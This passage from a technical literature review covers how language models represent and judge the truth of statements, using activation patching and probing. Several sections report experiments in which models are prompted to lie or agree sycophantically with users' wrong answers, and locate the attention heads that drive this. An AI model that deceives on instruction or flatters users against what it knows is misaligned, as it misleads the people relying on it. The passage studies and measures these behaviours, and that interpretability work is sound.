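| Gemma-2 2B, fine-tuned | RuleTaker | First sentence in early layers; almost no effect at its full stop | Same |
| OLMo 2 7B | Negated cities | Statement, then the tokens after it | Patches from the fine-tuned model into the base model (*Represented but misread*) |
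| Apertus 1.5 8B | Negated cities | Mainly the tokens after the statement | Same |
| Gemma 3 4B and 12B | Negated cities | Tokens after the statement from the middle layers; in 12B, the question and instruction before that | Patches from the instruct model into the base model (*Represented but misread*) |

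## How the model gets from the words to a verdict

A patching effect at the full stop leaves open whether the model works out the verdict there or copies it from an earlier token. For "The city of Chicago is in Canada", an obvious account of the whole computation has three steps:

1. **Retrieval.** At the city's name, the model adds what it has learned about Chicago to the residual stream, including its country.
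2. **Comparison.** At "Canada" or later, attention heads bring the retrieved country and the stated country together, and later components respond to whether they match.
3. **Storage.** The match or mismatch enters the hidden state at a later position, where heads at the colon can read it.

A model could also skip or merge some of these steps. It might never retrieve "United States" and instead respond to how strongly "Chicago" and "Canada" are associated. It might also delay the comparison until it reaches the colon.

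Most of the evidence comes from related tasks. The closest parallel for storage, outside the work on punctuation, is *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), which studies models that answer a question and then rate their confidence. The model formed the information behind the rating while producing its answer, before it was asked for a rating, and retrieved it later. A model can therefore compute an evaluation at one position and use it at another.

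### Retrieving the fact

Hochman and colleagues measured how early a fact becomes available. For each model, they used 2,000 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They then stopped the model from processing the name beyond a chosen layer by copying the name's hidden state after that layer into all later layers. The earliest layer at which they could do this and still get the correct answer ("German" in this example) averaged 4.6 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 8.0 in Qwen3 8B, although some facts took until layer 15 or even 20.

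In the same LLaMA model, true and false statements separate most clearly around layer 12. If the model processes cities like the subjects of these prompts, it has several layers in which to compare the two countries. However, most of the prompts named the relation ("mother tongue") before the subject, so the model could retrieve just the fact it needed. City statements put "is in" after the city's name. For the few prompts with this order, retrieval finished later in LLaMA but not in Qwen.

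*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that several mechanisms contribute to recalling a fact. None is sufficient alone, but their sum gives the right answer. Retrieval may therefore not produce a representation of just one country.

The model may not need to recall the answer to judge a statement. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that models can recognise the right answer to a reversed question among several options when they cannot produce it. The stated answer might act as a cue. In a statement about a city, "Canada" could also trigger retrieval, so the comparison might use the model's associations with both the country and the city.

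### Checking a sum

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, traced a comparison in detail. Each prompt contained a word problem and a worked solution, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The model completed "The above reasoning is" with a word like "valid" or "invalid". They used eight templates and four instruct models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Each pair of prompts contrasted a correct solution with one containing a wrong number, either in the equation or in the final sentence.

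The researchers used edge attribution patching, which scores the connections between components, to find the components responsible. For each template and type of error, they ranked the connections using 5,000 pairs. They then added connections from the top of the list until these alone reproduced 99% to 101% of the model's logit difference on another 1,000 pairs. This took between 100 and 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, 53 connections shared by all eight templates reproduced almost all of the logit difference for errors in the final sentence.

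Most of these connections were in the middle layers at the last number, with a smaller group in higher layers at the end of the prompt. The Chicago map has a similar layout, with influence at the end of the statement and later at the colon.

The circuit includes what Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads. One of them, in layer 12 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, compares the number in the final sentence with the result in the equation. Qwen treats each digit as a separate token. All the results lie between 10 and 19, so the first digits always match, and the head links them strongly in every prompt. It links the second digits strongly only when they also match.

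This check does not depend on whether 5 + 8 is actually 13. The models should therefore miss an error that appears in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." They usually did:

| Model | Accuracy, error in the equation only | Accuracy, same error in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
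| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 41.0% |

A pair counts as correct only if the model labels both solutions in the pair correctly, so random guessing would score 25%. A model that always gives both solutions the same label scores zero. Qwen-2.5-1.5B mostly labeled the repeated errors "valid".

Bertolazzi and colleagues also intervened on two to six consistency heads per model. While the model processed a repeated error, they replaced these heads' attention patterns with those from a prompt with an error only in the equation. Accuracy rose in all four models. However, a head's attention weights normally add up to one, and they multiplied the patched weights by 3.1 to 3.4. The experiment therefore shows that these heads can control the verdict when amplified, but it doesn't show how much they contribute at normal strength.

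All four models could do the arithmetic, and always predicted the right result when the prompt stopped at the equals sign. But the circuits for computing it were mostly in higher layers, and in Qwen-2.5-1.5B a probe could read the correct result only there. The consistency heads in layers 12 and 13 could not use the result because the model had not yet computed it.

Phi-3-Mini fits this explanation, since probes could read the correct result in its middle layers and it caught more of the repeated errors than any other model. Qwen-2.5-Math fits less well because it caught the fewest, even though Bertolazzi and colleagues mention moderate probe accuracy in its middle layers too.

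To make the result available in an earlier layer of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, they then added the layer 22 hidden state at the first digit of the equation's result to the residual stream in layer 1 at the second digit. These positions make sense because, in high layers, the state at the first digit contains the model's prediction of the second. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by around 81 percentage points, with little loss on errors in the equation alone. The model could not have achieved this gain just by answering "invalid" more often, because it also had to label the correct solutions "valid". The gains were large in Qwen-2.5-Math and Phi-3-Mini but modest in Llama.

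For city statements, this suggests that the model has to retrieve the city's country before it begins the comparison. A model might complete "The city of Chicago is in" correctly but misjudge a statement about Chicago because it retrieves the country too late. One could test this by locking each city's name to find the layer at which its country becomes available, then checking whether the model makes more errors on cities whose countries become available in later layers.

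The components that make the comparison may also differ between models. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) identified components shared by three other judging tasks, then measured how many of them a model also uses to verify factual claims. Gemma-3-12B used far more of them than Qwen2.5-7B. Gemma may therefore rely more on general judging components to verify facts, while Qwen may use more specialised ones.

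### Evidence in the answer itself

Information about truth can also reach a hidden state without a comparison between question and answer. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model's own answer to a question is false. They used 12 models, from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3-70B, and four question sets: PopQA, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions.

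They mainly used attention knockout. For "What is the capital of South Carolina?", they stopped all later tokens from attending to the key words, "South Carolina" and "capital", in every layer up to the one the probe reads. They called an example question-anchored if this flipped the probe's prediction and answer-anchored if it did not.

They defined the two groups by whether the prediction flipped, which partly guarantees the large difference they report between them. Two further tests are more informative. In the first, they replaced the key words in the question with those from another question, which they call token patching, although it changes the input text rather than an activation. The probe's prediction flipped much more often for question-anchored examples, and replacing random words had less effect. In the second, they removed the question and ran the model on its answer alone.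 The probe's predictions changed substantially for question-anchored examples but hardly at all for answer-anchored ones.

We would expect the question-anchored signal if the model used retrieval and comparison. The models also answered questions with this signal more accurately, and in PopQA those questions were about better-known subjects, for which a model is more likely to have a fact to retrieve.

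The answer-anchored signal could have several sources. The probe may have learned that certain kinds of answers are often wrong. Some answers also contain enough information to check without the question. In Luo and colleagues' example, the model answers "Columbia" and goes on to mention the South Carolina State House, so the answer also names the state. With balanced city statements, the country alone doesn't indicate whether the statement is true.

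All these experiments measure the probe's prediction, not the model's answer. Luo and colleagues also asked the models directly whether their answers were true. The table compares the two for Llama-3-8B by AUC, as a percentage (50 is chance).

| Question set | Probe | Model's own verdict |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 88.7 | 55.9 |
| TriviaQA | 77.6 | 49.9 |
| HotpotQA | 82.2 | 52.1 |
| Natural Questions | 70.2 | 53.3 |

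The model's own verdict was close to chance even where the probe did well. This may be partly because Llama-3-8B is a base model, which isn't trained to follow a request for a verdict. To find out whether either pathway affects the model's output, a researcher would have to repeat the knockouts and measure the model's own choice between TRUE and FALSE.

### More than one route to the same fact

Even the retrieval step has no single location. After finding the layer where a fact became available, Hochman and colleagues searched for the layers the model needed to retrieve it. They passed Angela Merkel's name through selected layers only and filled the skipped ones with hidden states from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still output "German", it did not need the skipped layers.

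| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the first path found, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different path that also works | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Average layer where the alternative path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

For about a third of the prompts, combining the start of one path with the end of the other also worked. Hochman and colleagues caution that the alternative paths may play no part in a normal run. The layer where these paths end also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received the name's own earlier state instead of one from the Bill Gates prompt, the alternative paths in LLaMA ended at layer 17.7 on average.

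The hidden state at the end of a path was often not enough to produce the answer. When Hochman and colleagues supplied it to all later layers but left the other person's states in the earlier ones, LLaMA failed on 44.5% of the facts and Qwen on 56.1%. Later tokens evidently needed information from the name at several layers. An ordinary patch at the city's name has the same limitation.

Some models also compensate when a component fails, which is called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect, and Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over when the usual ones stop working (both cited by Hochman and colleagues). *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tracked self-repair in Pythia-410M by removing ten retrieval heads one at a time. As the remaining retrieval heads contributed less, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copying suppressed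 it less and less.

An invented example shows how this can mislead a patching experiment. Suppose component A in layer 10 compares the countries and adds +3 to the log-probability difference D for a match or −3 for a mismatch. Component B in layer 20 makes the same comparison and fills two thirds of any gap between A's output and the correct value, so it adds nothing when A works normally.

| Run | A | B | D |
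|---|---|---|---|
| True statement | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| False statement | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| False statement, A patched from the true run | +3 | −4 | −1 |
| False statement, B patched from the true run | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| False statement, A and B both patched | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| True statement, A removed | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| False statement, A removed | 0 | −2 | −2 |

In the unaltered runs, A alone determines the answer. But patching A gives a normalized effect of only 0.33, because B pushes the answer back towards FALSE. The answer doesn't flip, so an experiment that counts flips would miss both components.

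The same experiment can also point to the wrong location for the computation. If another intervention, such as added noise, has disabled A, patching B switches the answer completely. The experiment would then locate the comparison in layer 20, although B contributes nothing in an undamaged model. Patching A and B together reveals their combined effect, but a researcher first has to suspect that B exists. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for components like B by removing the main circuit and checking which components become important only afterwards.

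Hase and colleagues found that the best layers for editing a fact are often not those that tracing identifies. Redundancy may also help explain this finding. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit can succeed by changing any step the computation needs, even if the model stores the fact elsewhere.

### What happens after a wrong answer

If a model retrieves the right answer and then encounters a wrong one, its hidden states might show the conflict. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, looked for this in four models with 300 queries. In one, the text mentions an ambulance in the US and ends in "Dial:", followed by either 911 or the British number, 999. Marín applied the model's output matrix to the hidden state at this last token in every layer and calculated

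κ = P(right answer) / (P(right answer) + P(wrong answer))

When the text contained the wrong answer, κ fell to 0.08 in the later layers of LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B. Marín concludes that the models retrieve the right answer and suppress it.

The method does not support this conclusion. By the time the model processes "999", the answer is already in the text, and the model uses the hidden state there to predict what comes next. A κ of 0.08 means this state favours "999" over "911" by 0.92 to 0.08. When the text contained the right answer, κ rose to between 0.77 and 0.90 across the models that showed the effect. In both cases, the state favours the number the model has just processed. A lasting trace of the current token would produce this pattern even if the model retrieved no fact. Marín also compares the effect to confirmation bias.

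In LLaMA-2-13B, the hidden states for right and wrong answers moved apart in the middle layers, where their cosine similarity fell to 0.49. In a control condition with neutral queries, where no fact determines the answer, the similarity still fell to 0.59. Most of the separation therefore seems to come from having two different tokens in the text.

Marín also reports that these effects are absent in Qwen2 1.5B but appear in a 1.6-billion-parameter model, and suggests that factual processing may require a minimum size. A measurement problem is more likely, because a working model has to encode which token it has just processed, yet Qwen2's hidden states after different answers were almost identical in every layer, and κ was 0.50 for both. Marín mentions that the probe had only one valid layer in this model. Probes have also separated true from false statements fairly well in a smaller Qwen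 model, with half a billion parameters.

The attention results are more relevant to comparison. In LLaMA-2-13B, the words that determine the answer, such as "US", received 62% of the attention that went to the annotated keywords when the model answered correctly and 46% when it answered incorrectly. The consistency heads also attend more strongly when two items match. However, Marín did not change any component, so this is only a correlation.

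### Why a model would compute truth at all

Training rewards a language model for predicting the next token, not for checking whether statements are true. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that checking helps with prediction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false near false. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat.

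They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles labeled for whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events were labeled "certainly false". Two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict (0.09% of pairs, compared with 0.044%). This evidence is indirect, because the label marks events that the article reports as not having happened, and an accurate article can contain many of those.

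To see what a model would learn from such text, they trained a very small transformer on sequences of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. An example is "France Paris Japan Tokyo", where each attribute is a capital. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random. A model that knows the capitals can predict the last token better if it also detects whether the first pair is correct. With many possible attributes, this reduces its average prediction loss by

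H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits. The saving is one bit when half the sequences are correct and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The simplest version has one attention layer and no MLP. It learns to detect a correct pair by cancellation. In simplified form, with [Paris] standing for the direction that represents Paris, the attention layer adds these vectors to the residual stream:

- "France" contributes [Paris] − [France].
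- "Paris" contributes [France] − [Paris].
- "Rome" contributes [Italy] − [Rome].

For "France Paris", the sum is zero. For "France Rome", it is [Paris] − [France] + [Italy] − [Rome], which has a squared length of 4 if the four directions are orthogonal unit vectors. In the trained model, the weights are not exactly equal, so the terms for a correct pair cancel only partly, but they still leave a shorter vector than an incorrect pair does.

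Truth becomes linearly readable only after normalization, which rescales the hidden state to a fixed length and so turns this difference in length into a difference in confidence. If the first pair is correct, it leaves less behind in the hidden state, so the information about "Japan" takes up more of the rescaled state and the model predicts "Tokyo" more confidently. An incorrect pair leaves more behind, which makes the prediction less certain.

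In this model, retrieval and comparison happen in one attention layer. The model also retrieves in both directions, from country to capital and from capital to country. That would let a stated answer act as a cue, as the results on recognition without recall suggest.

When the model also learned its embeddings and attention, with ρ = 0.99, it memorised the correct pairs within about 1,000 training batches but began to encode truth only after about 7,500. It still learned to encode truth when 99.9% of the sequences were correct, but not when all of them were. Small transformers with MLPs, trained on ordinary sentences about one relation at a time, also memorised first and encoded truth later.

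Ravfogel and colleagues also tested whether Llama-3-8B responds to the truth of earlier sentences. It gave the correct completion of a factual sentence 4.55 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. Adding a truth direction at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct completion, even after false sentences. Both results fit the hypothesis, but neither shows that Llama uses the cancellation mechanism, and the researchers think a full-size model is unlikely to work in exactly this way. In the small model, "true" means only that an attribute is the usual one for its subject in the training data.

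Even these small models placed the verdict at different tokens after learning the same task from the same kind of data. In some training runs, models with more than one layer encoded truth at the first attribute and then copied it to the second subject, much like a summary at the end of a statement. In other runs, the second subject attended directly to both words of the first pair.

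## Which attention heads carry truth to the answer

Patching whole hidden states shows that information about Chicago has reached the full stop, and later the colon, but not which attention heads moved it there. To find them, researchers patch the outputs of individual heads.

### Patching one head

At each position, head k produces a short vector z, which a matrix W_k converts into the head's contribution to the residual stream. The attention term a(i, ℓ) is the sum of these contributions over all the heads in the layer. Replacing the target's z with the source's therefore changes the hidden state at that layer by

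W_k (z_S − z_T)

In LLaMA-2-70B, z has 128 components and a hidden state has 8,192. The model has 64 heads in each of its 80 layers, or 5,120 in total.

Patching one head is often not enough to change the answer. Suppose five heads each add 1 to the log-probability difference D for a true statement and subtract 1 for a false one. Patching one of them on a false statement raises D from −5 to −3, so the answer stays FALSE. Patching three raises D to 1 and flips the answer. Self-repair, in which other parts of the model compensate for a patch, can also hide a head's effect. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) studied heads that pick out the items in a list that meet some condition. Patching a single head was often too weak because the remaining filter heads and backup mechanisms counteracted the change.

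Researchers therefore usually search for groups of heads. They can rank heads by their individual effects and patch the top few together, or they can build the group greedily. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) uses the greedy method, suppressing at each step the head that causes the largest further drop while the heads already chosen stay suppressed. This identifies heads that have little effect when suppressed alone because another head does the same job.

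A third method starts with a large group of heads that works when patched together, then leaves out one head at a time. This method can also miss heads that contribute. In the invented example, patching all five heads gives D = +5, and leaving any one out gives +3. The answer is TRUE either way, so a search that only counts correct answers would miss all five.

### Two kinds of prompt pair

The Chicago experiment uses true–false pairs, in which the two prompts differ only in whether the statement is true. Most head-level work instead uses honest–lying pairs, in which the statement stays the same but one prompt has an instruction to answer honestly and the other an instruction to lie. "Lying" here means only that the model gives the wrong answer because of the instruction.

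Patching a head can have an effect only if the head's output differs between the two runs, so the two kinds of pair can reveal different heads.

| What the head's output encodes | True–false pair, honest instruction | Honest–lying pair, same statement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the statement is true | Differs | Same |
| Whether to answer honestly | Same | Differs |
| The coming answer | Differs | Differs |

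Honest–lying pairs cannot reveal a head that carries the statement's truth in the same form under both instructions. They find heads that affect how the model uses its judgment, and other heads may deliver that judgment. Even a complete list of the heads responsible for lying could therefore omit the ones that matter most for the Chicago prompt.

### Forty-six heads in LLaMA-2-70b-chat

The best-known head-level experiment on true and false statements uses pairs of prompts, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to lie. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023) reports this experiment on LLaMA-2-70b-chat, with statements on six topics, including cities, companies and scientific facts. It includes a statement only if the much smaller LLaMA-2-7b-chat, when prompted to be truthful, gave the correct answer with a probability above 0.85. The larger model's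 wrong answers were therefore unlikely to come from a lack of knowledge.

When told to lie and answer in one word, the model leaned towards "False" whatever the statement, because it tended to write filler before "True". Campbell and colleagues got it to lie consistently by writing the start of its reply themselves, for example "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely". With the best prompts, accuracy was above 95% under honest instructions and below 5% under instructions to lie. Guessing would give about 50%, so accuracy below 5% means the model distinguishes true statements from false ones and reverses its answers. The same prompts worked poorly on the 7B and 13B chat models.

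They first copied the outputs of all heads in five consecutive layers from the honest run into the lying run, at the last 25 token positions. Counting from the end lines up matching tokens even though the two instructions differ in length. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised the lying run's accuracy on scientific facts from about 2% to 63%.

Those five layers contain 320 heads. To narrow them down, Campbell and colleagues left one head at a time unpatched, patched the rest, and measured accuracy on 50 statements. For most heads this made no difference, but accuracy fell for 46 of them, or 0.9% of the heads in the model.

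Patching only these 46 heads gave 83% accuracy on scientific facts, well above the result for all 320. Campbell and colleagues suggest that either some of the other heads inhibit honest answers, since leaving certain heads out had raised accuracy, or patching so many heads at once adds noise.

The count of 46 heads is approximate. With 50 statements, accuracy moves in steps of 2 percentage points, so a head could qualify because leaving it out changed a single answer. Some of the 46 may have qualified by chance, and the search may have missed heads that duplicate one another. The full set of scientific facts presumably also includes the 50 statements from the search, so the other five topics are a better test.

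| Topic | Honest prompt | Lying prompt | Lying prompt, heads from honest run | Honest prompt, heads from lying run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 96.2% | 4.4% | 83.0% | 19.5% |
| Cities | 83.9% | 4.5% | 68.8% | 48.2% |
| Companies | 98.4% | 3.1% | 72.1% | 9.3% |
| Animals | 89.9% | 5.1% | 63.5% | 13.1% |
| Inventions | 81.1% | 19.7% | 40.2% | 35.4% |
| Chemical elements | 64.8% | 15.1% | 46.0% | 40.0% |

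If the patch only made the model guess at random, accuracy would rise from 4% to 50%. Accuracy on cities, companies and animals was higher than 50%, so the patch restored some correct judgments on those topics. Accuracy on inventions and elements did not exceed 50%, although the model did poorly on elements even when prompted to be honest.

Patching the 46 heads also worked with other lying instructions, sometimes better than with the one used to find them. When the prompt asked for answers "in a lying manner" and the reply began "Sure thing, I can follow your instructions", patching raised accuracy to between 89% and 99% on all six topics. For cities and companies, accuracy was the same as in the honest run.

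Patching failed with other combinations of instruction and reply opening. When the instruction was to answer "in an inaccurate manner" and the reply opened differently, accuracy after patching was only 28% to 53%. Switching to the "Sure thing" opening raised it to 46% to 78%, so the effect of the heads depends on wording unrelated to the statement.

One instruction was to output "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones. The model mostly gave the correct answers anyway, with accuracy of up to 99% before patching, so there were few incorrect answers for patching to correct.

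Patching in reverse, from the lying run into the honest one, often made the model lie (last column of the table). But when the prompt told the model to answer "in a deceptive manner", patching the 46 heads from the honest run into the lying one raised accuracy on companies from 2.3% to 97.7%, while the reverse patch lowered it only from 98.4% to 95.3%. For that prompt, the heads' outputs are enough to make the model answer honestly but not to make it lie, so something else in the lying run must contribute.

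### How far back the patch must reach

Campbell and colleagues also varied how many positions they patched, always counting back from the end of the prompt.

| Positions patched | Accuracy, scientific facts | Accuracy, cities |
|---|---|---|
| Last 25 | 83.0% | 68.8% |
| Last 20 | 81.1% | 67.9% |
| Last 15 | 70.4% | 65.2% |
| Last 10 | 35.2% | 49.1% |
| Last 5 | 35.2% | 49.1% |
| Last 1 | 8.8% | 12.5% |

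Patching the final position alone has little effect. Much of these heads' effect evidently comes from their outputs at earlier tokens, which later heads then read. Extending the patch from the last 5 positions to the last 10 changes nothing, and Campbell and colleagues infer that the 46 heads do nothing relevant to the answer at the added positions. The largest gain on scientific facts comes from extending the patch from 10 positions to 15.

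The reply's opening, "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely", is about twelve tokens long. The five positions with a large effect therefore probably cover the first words of this opening and part of the marker that ends the user's turn, and the statement comes before them. If so, patching the statement adds about 13 points for scientific facts and 4 for cities.

This result is consistent with LLaMA-2 evaluating the statement's truth at the end of the statement and applying the instruction afterwards. Both runs contain the same statement, so if the model evaluates it in the same way under both instructions, patching those positions changes nothing. The patched ranges are also nested, so a gain from adding five positions does not show what patching those five alone would do.

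### Where the probes reverse

Campbell and colleagues also trained a probe on each head's output at the last position, using the honest prompts, and tested it on the lying ones. In the early-middle layers, many of these probes still worked, with accuracies of up to 90%. After about layer 23, many did much worse than chance, with accuracies as low as 10%. In these later layers, probes trained on the lying prompts also learned directions nearly opposite to those learned from the honest prompts.

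A probe with an accuracy of 10% separates true statements from false ones well but swaps the labels. The heads' outputs before layer 23 therefore contain something that tracks the statement's truth under both instructions. After layer 23, many heads' outputs contain something that reverses when the instruction is reversed, as the answer the model is about to give would. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then negates this estimate in layers 19 to 23.

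The property that reverses could be a "truth" bit, an "intent" bit, something tied to the answer tokens, or something with no simple name. For the late probes, intent alone is the least likely of these. Every statement in the lying condition comes with the same instruction, so a probe could not separate the statements using a head that encoded only the instruction.

The 46 heads are harder to interpret, because an honest–lying patch would work whether they encode the instruction or the answer. A crossed patch could distinguish the two. It would insert the heads' outputs from an honest run on a false statement into a lying run on a true statement. The answer in both runs is "False". If the heads encode the instruction, the patched model should judge the true statement honestly and answer "True", but if they encode the answer, it should still answer "False". Campbell and colleagues did not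 run this test.

Two further experiments suggest that layers 19 to 23 do more than write the answer. Campbell and colleagues calculated how much each layer's attention output directly favours the correct answer word over the wrong one. Layers 45 to 75 contributed most of this direct effect and layers before 40 contributed almost none, so the 46 heads must act through later components.

In the other experiment, they erased all linearly readable information about truth from five layers at a time, at the last 15 positions. Few choices of layers noticeably affected accuracy, and the largest effects came from layers 19 to 23 and 25 to 29. Unlike the honest–lying patch, this erasure directly removes the difference between true and false statements. The result suggests that the model uses truth-related information in these layers, but it does not show which heads supply that information.

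### Layers 13 to 15 in Llama-3.1-8B

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, looked for such heads in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it whether statements were true, after a system prompt that told it either to answer honestly or to lie. They used 20 lying prompts with up to 100 examples each. For each head, they computed the mean activation in the lying run, inserted it into the honest run, and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer shifted.

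Most heads had little or no effect when patched individually. The influential ones were concentrated in layers 13 to 15 of the model's 32. Yang and colleagues then patched the top-ranked heads together, in groups of up to 30. A few recovered most of the effect, while the same number of random heads recovered almost none of it.

Using mean activations affects how the results should be interpreted. If the mean covers equal numbers of true and false statements, their differences largely average out, while information about the instruction remains. Patching in this mean could make the model lie by supplying the instruction. It could also just erase a head's information about the statement, which would weaken the correct answer without producing a lie.

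Yang and colleagues found a reversal like the one in LLaMA-2-70b-chat. In each layer, they computed the direction from the average false statement to the average true one, separately for honest and lying prompts. The two directions were roughly parallel in early layers, began to separate around layer 9, and were nearly opposite in late layers.

Patching the top heads made the honest run's direction rotate too, so the same heads influence both the answer and the rotation. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two have a common cause, not that the rotation produces the lie. The rotation is also not specific to truth, since the direction separating "left" from "right" rotated in the same way when the model had to describe a table from the viewpoint of the person sitting opposite.

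Llama-3.1-8B seems to process negation in layers near those it uses for lying. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) patched the output of whole attention layers at the final token and found that those around layer 14 were important for handling negation, with similar results in Mistral-7B. Lying and negation both require the model to reverse a judgment, but it is not known whether the same heads do both.

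Researchers have also found small groups of heads with other methods. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), setting 12 of a model's 1,024 heads to zero reduced lying to the model's usual rate of wrong answers. Those heads were chosen by a greedy search for the largest reduction in lying, which partly explains why so few were needed.

Results like these need controls, because any search ranks some heads highest. Yang and colleagues compared their heads with random ones, but Campbell and colleagues report no test of 46 random heads from the same layers. Even a comparison with random heads doesn't show whether the selected heads are specific to the task. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), five heads selected for a copying task had a clearly larger effect than random heads, but their effects on copying and arithmetic did not differ significantly (p = 0.078).

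*The Point of No Return* (2026), which studies deception in models' written reasoning, adds a useful control for patching between honest and lying runs. It replaces the selected heads' activations with ones from unrelated deceptive texts. If this reduced deception as much as patching in honest activations does, disrupting the heads would be enough to explain the effect.

### True–false pairs

Very few head-level patching experiments use true and false statements under the same instruction. The closest case comes from a study of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) compared two kinds of prompt built from trivia questions. In one, a user proposes a right or wrong answer and asks, "Am I correct?" In the other, the model judges whether a statement giving the right or wrong answer is true or false. Pandey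 calls the second task "factual lying", but the model isn't told to lie, so these are ordinary true–false pairs.

In three models, Pandey patched each head's output from the run with the right answer into the run with the wrong one. This gave a grid of effects for each task, with one value per head. The table shows how strongly the two grids correlate and how many of the 15 most influential heads they share.

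| Model | Pairs | Correlation between grids | Shared heads in the top 15 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30 | 0.93 | 11 | 0.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 30 | 0.78 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 150 | 0.49 | 3 | 0.2 |

All three overlaps exceed chance. The last column uses Pandey's formula for chance overlap, 15² divided by the number of heads. By that formula, Llama's overlap is about 14 times chance, although the paper prints 2.8. Even so, only 3 of Llama's top 15 heads for judging statements are also among its top 15 for sycophancy. The evidence that the same heads serve both tasks is much stronger for the two small models than for Llama, the largest model Pandey patched head by head.

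Heads that can change a judgment may not be necessary for it. In Gemma-2-2B, Pandey zeroed the 13 heads that ranked highly for both tasks on a measure that takes less compute. Sycophantic agreement rose from 28% to 81%, but accuracy on the statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Either other heads can compute the judgment instead, or the shared heads matter mainly for preventing sycophancy. Zeroing the shared heads in Qwen3-8B also left accuracy unchanged, but accuracy there was already at chance (50%), so this result doesn't show whether the heads are necessary.

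On the sycophancy prompts, the top shared heads in Gemma attend to much the same tokens whether the user is right or wrong, including punctuation and fixed words of the prompt, but they copy different content from them. The information about correctness has therefore already reached those tokens, as it would if the model used summarization and gathered it at punctuation first. The sentiment heads in Pythia that read from commas work similarly.

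*Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (Ni, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account of a path through individual heads, using statements whose truth depends on the prompt. The researchers gave Vicuna-33B, a 60-layer model, a few short facts such as "Steven is selfless" and then asked whether it could infer that Steven is altruistic. They used attribution patching to trace its Yes or No answer back through the model.

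The trace led to four heads in layers 14 and 15 that act at the last word of the statement being judged. Two "True heads" attend strongly from that word to the subject when the statement matches the facts, and two "False heads" do so when it does not. They resemble the consistency-checking heads that compare two numbers in a worked solution, except that separate heads respond to a mismatch. An MLP then processes the result at the same word, another head carries it to the end of the prompt, and an MLP in layer 36 turns it into Yes or No. The Chicago map suggests the same sequence, from the end of the statement to the final token.

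To test these heads, Ni and colleagues intervened on them according to the right answer. When it was Yes, they forced the True heads to attend as expected and disabled the False heads, and when it was No, they did the reverse. Average accuracy rose by 17 percentage points in Vicuna-7B, 14 in the 13B model and 6 in the 33B model. Because they used the right answer to decide which heads to activate, the gain shows that the heads can control the model's answer but doesn't show that they usually determine it.

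Ni and colleagues also ran statements from the datasets of Marks and Tegmark through Vicuna-33B. A small classifier given only how strongly the four heads attended to other tokens labelled 85.6% of the statements correctly, close to the model's own 89.7%. The heads therefore respond to truth about the world as well as to facts in the prompt. But this evidence comes from a probe, and they did not patch the heads on these statements.

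*A Implies B* (2024) patched attention heads on logic puzzles that contain the facts "A is false. B is true." and end with a question about the truth value of another letter. Patching the queries of its "decision heads" at the final colon affected the answer, but patching their values did not. Queries determine where a head attends, and values determine what it copies. The truth values in these puzzles are words in the prompt, so the model can look them up without computing whether a statement is true.

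No known published experiment traces, head by head, how truth information reaches the answer for a statement like "The city of Chicago is in Canada". Marks and Tegmark patched only whole hidden states, as did Du and colleagues. In LLaMA-2-13B, which has 40 heads per layer, patching every head separately at the nine positions from the city name onwards would take 14,400 runs per pair of statements. Gradient estimates are fairly accurate for most heads, so they could narrow the search to a shortlist. Path patching could then test whether heads at the colon read the output of heads at the full stop.

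### Heads chosen by probes

Instead of patching, researchers often train a probe on each head and select the heads whose probes are most accurate. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) shifted the outputs of a limited number of heads along learned directions while the model generated its answers. This raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a fine-tuned LLaMA model, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

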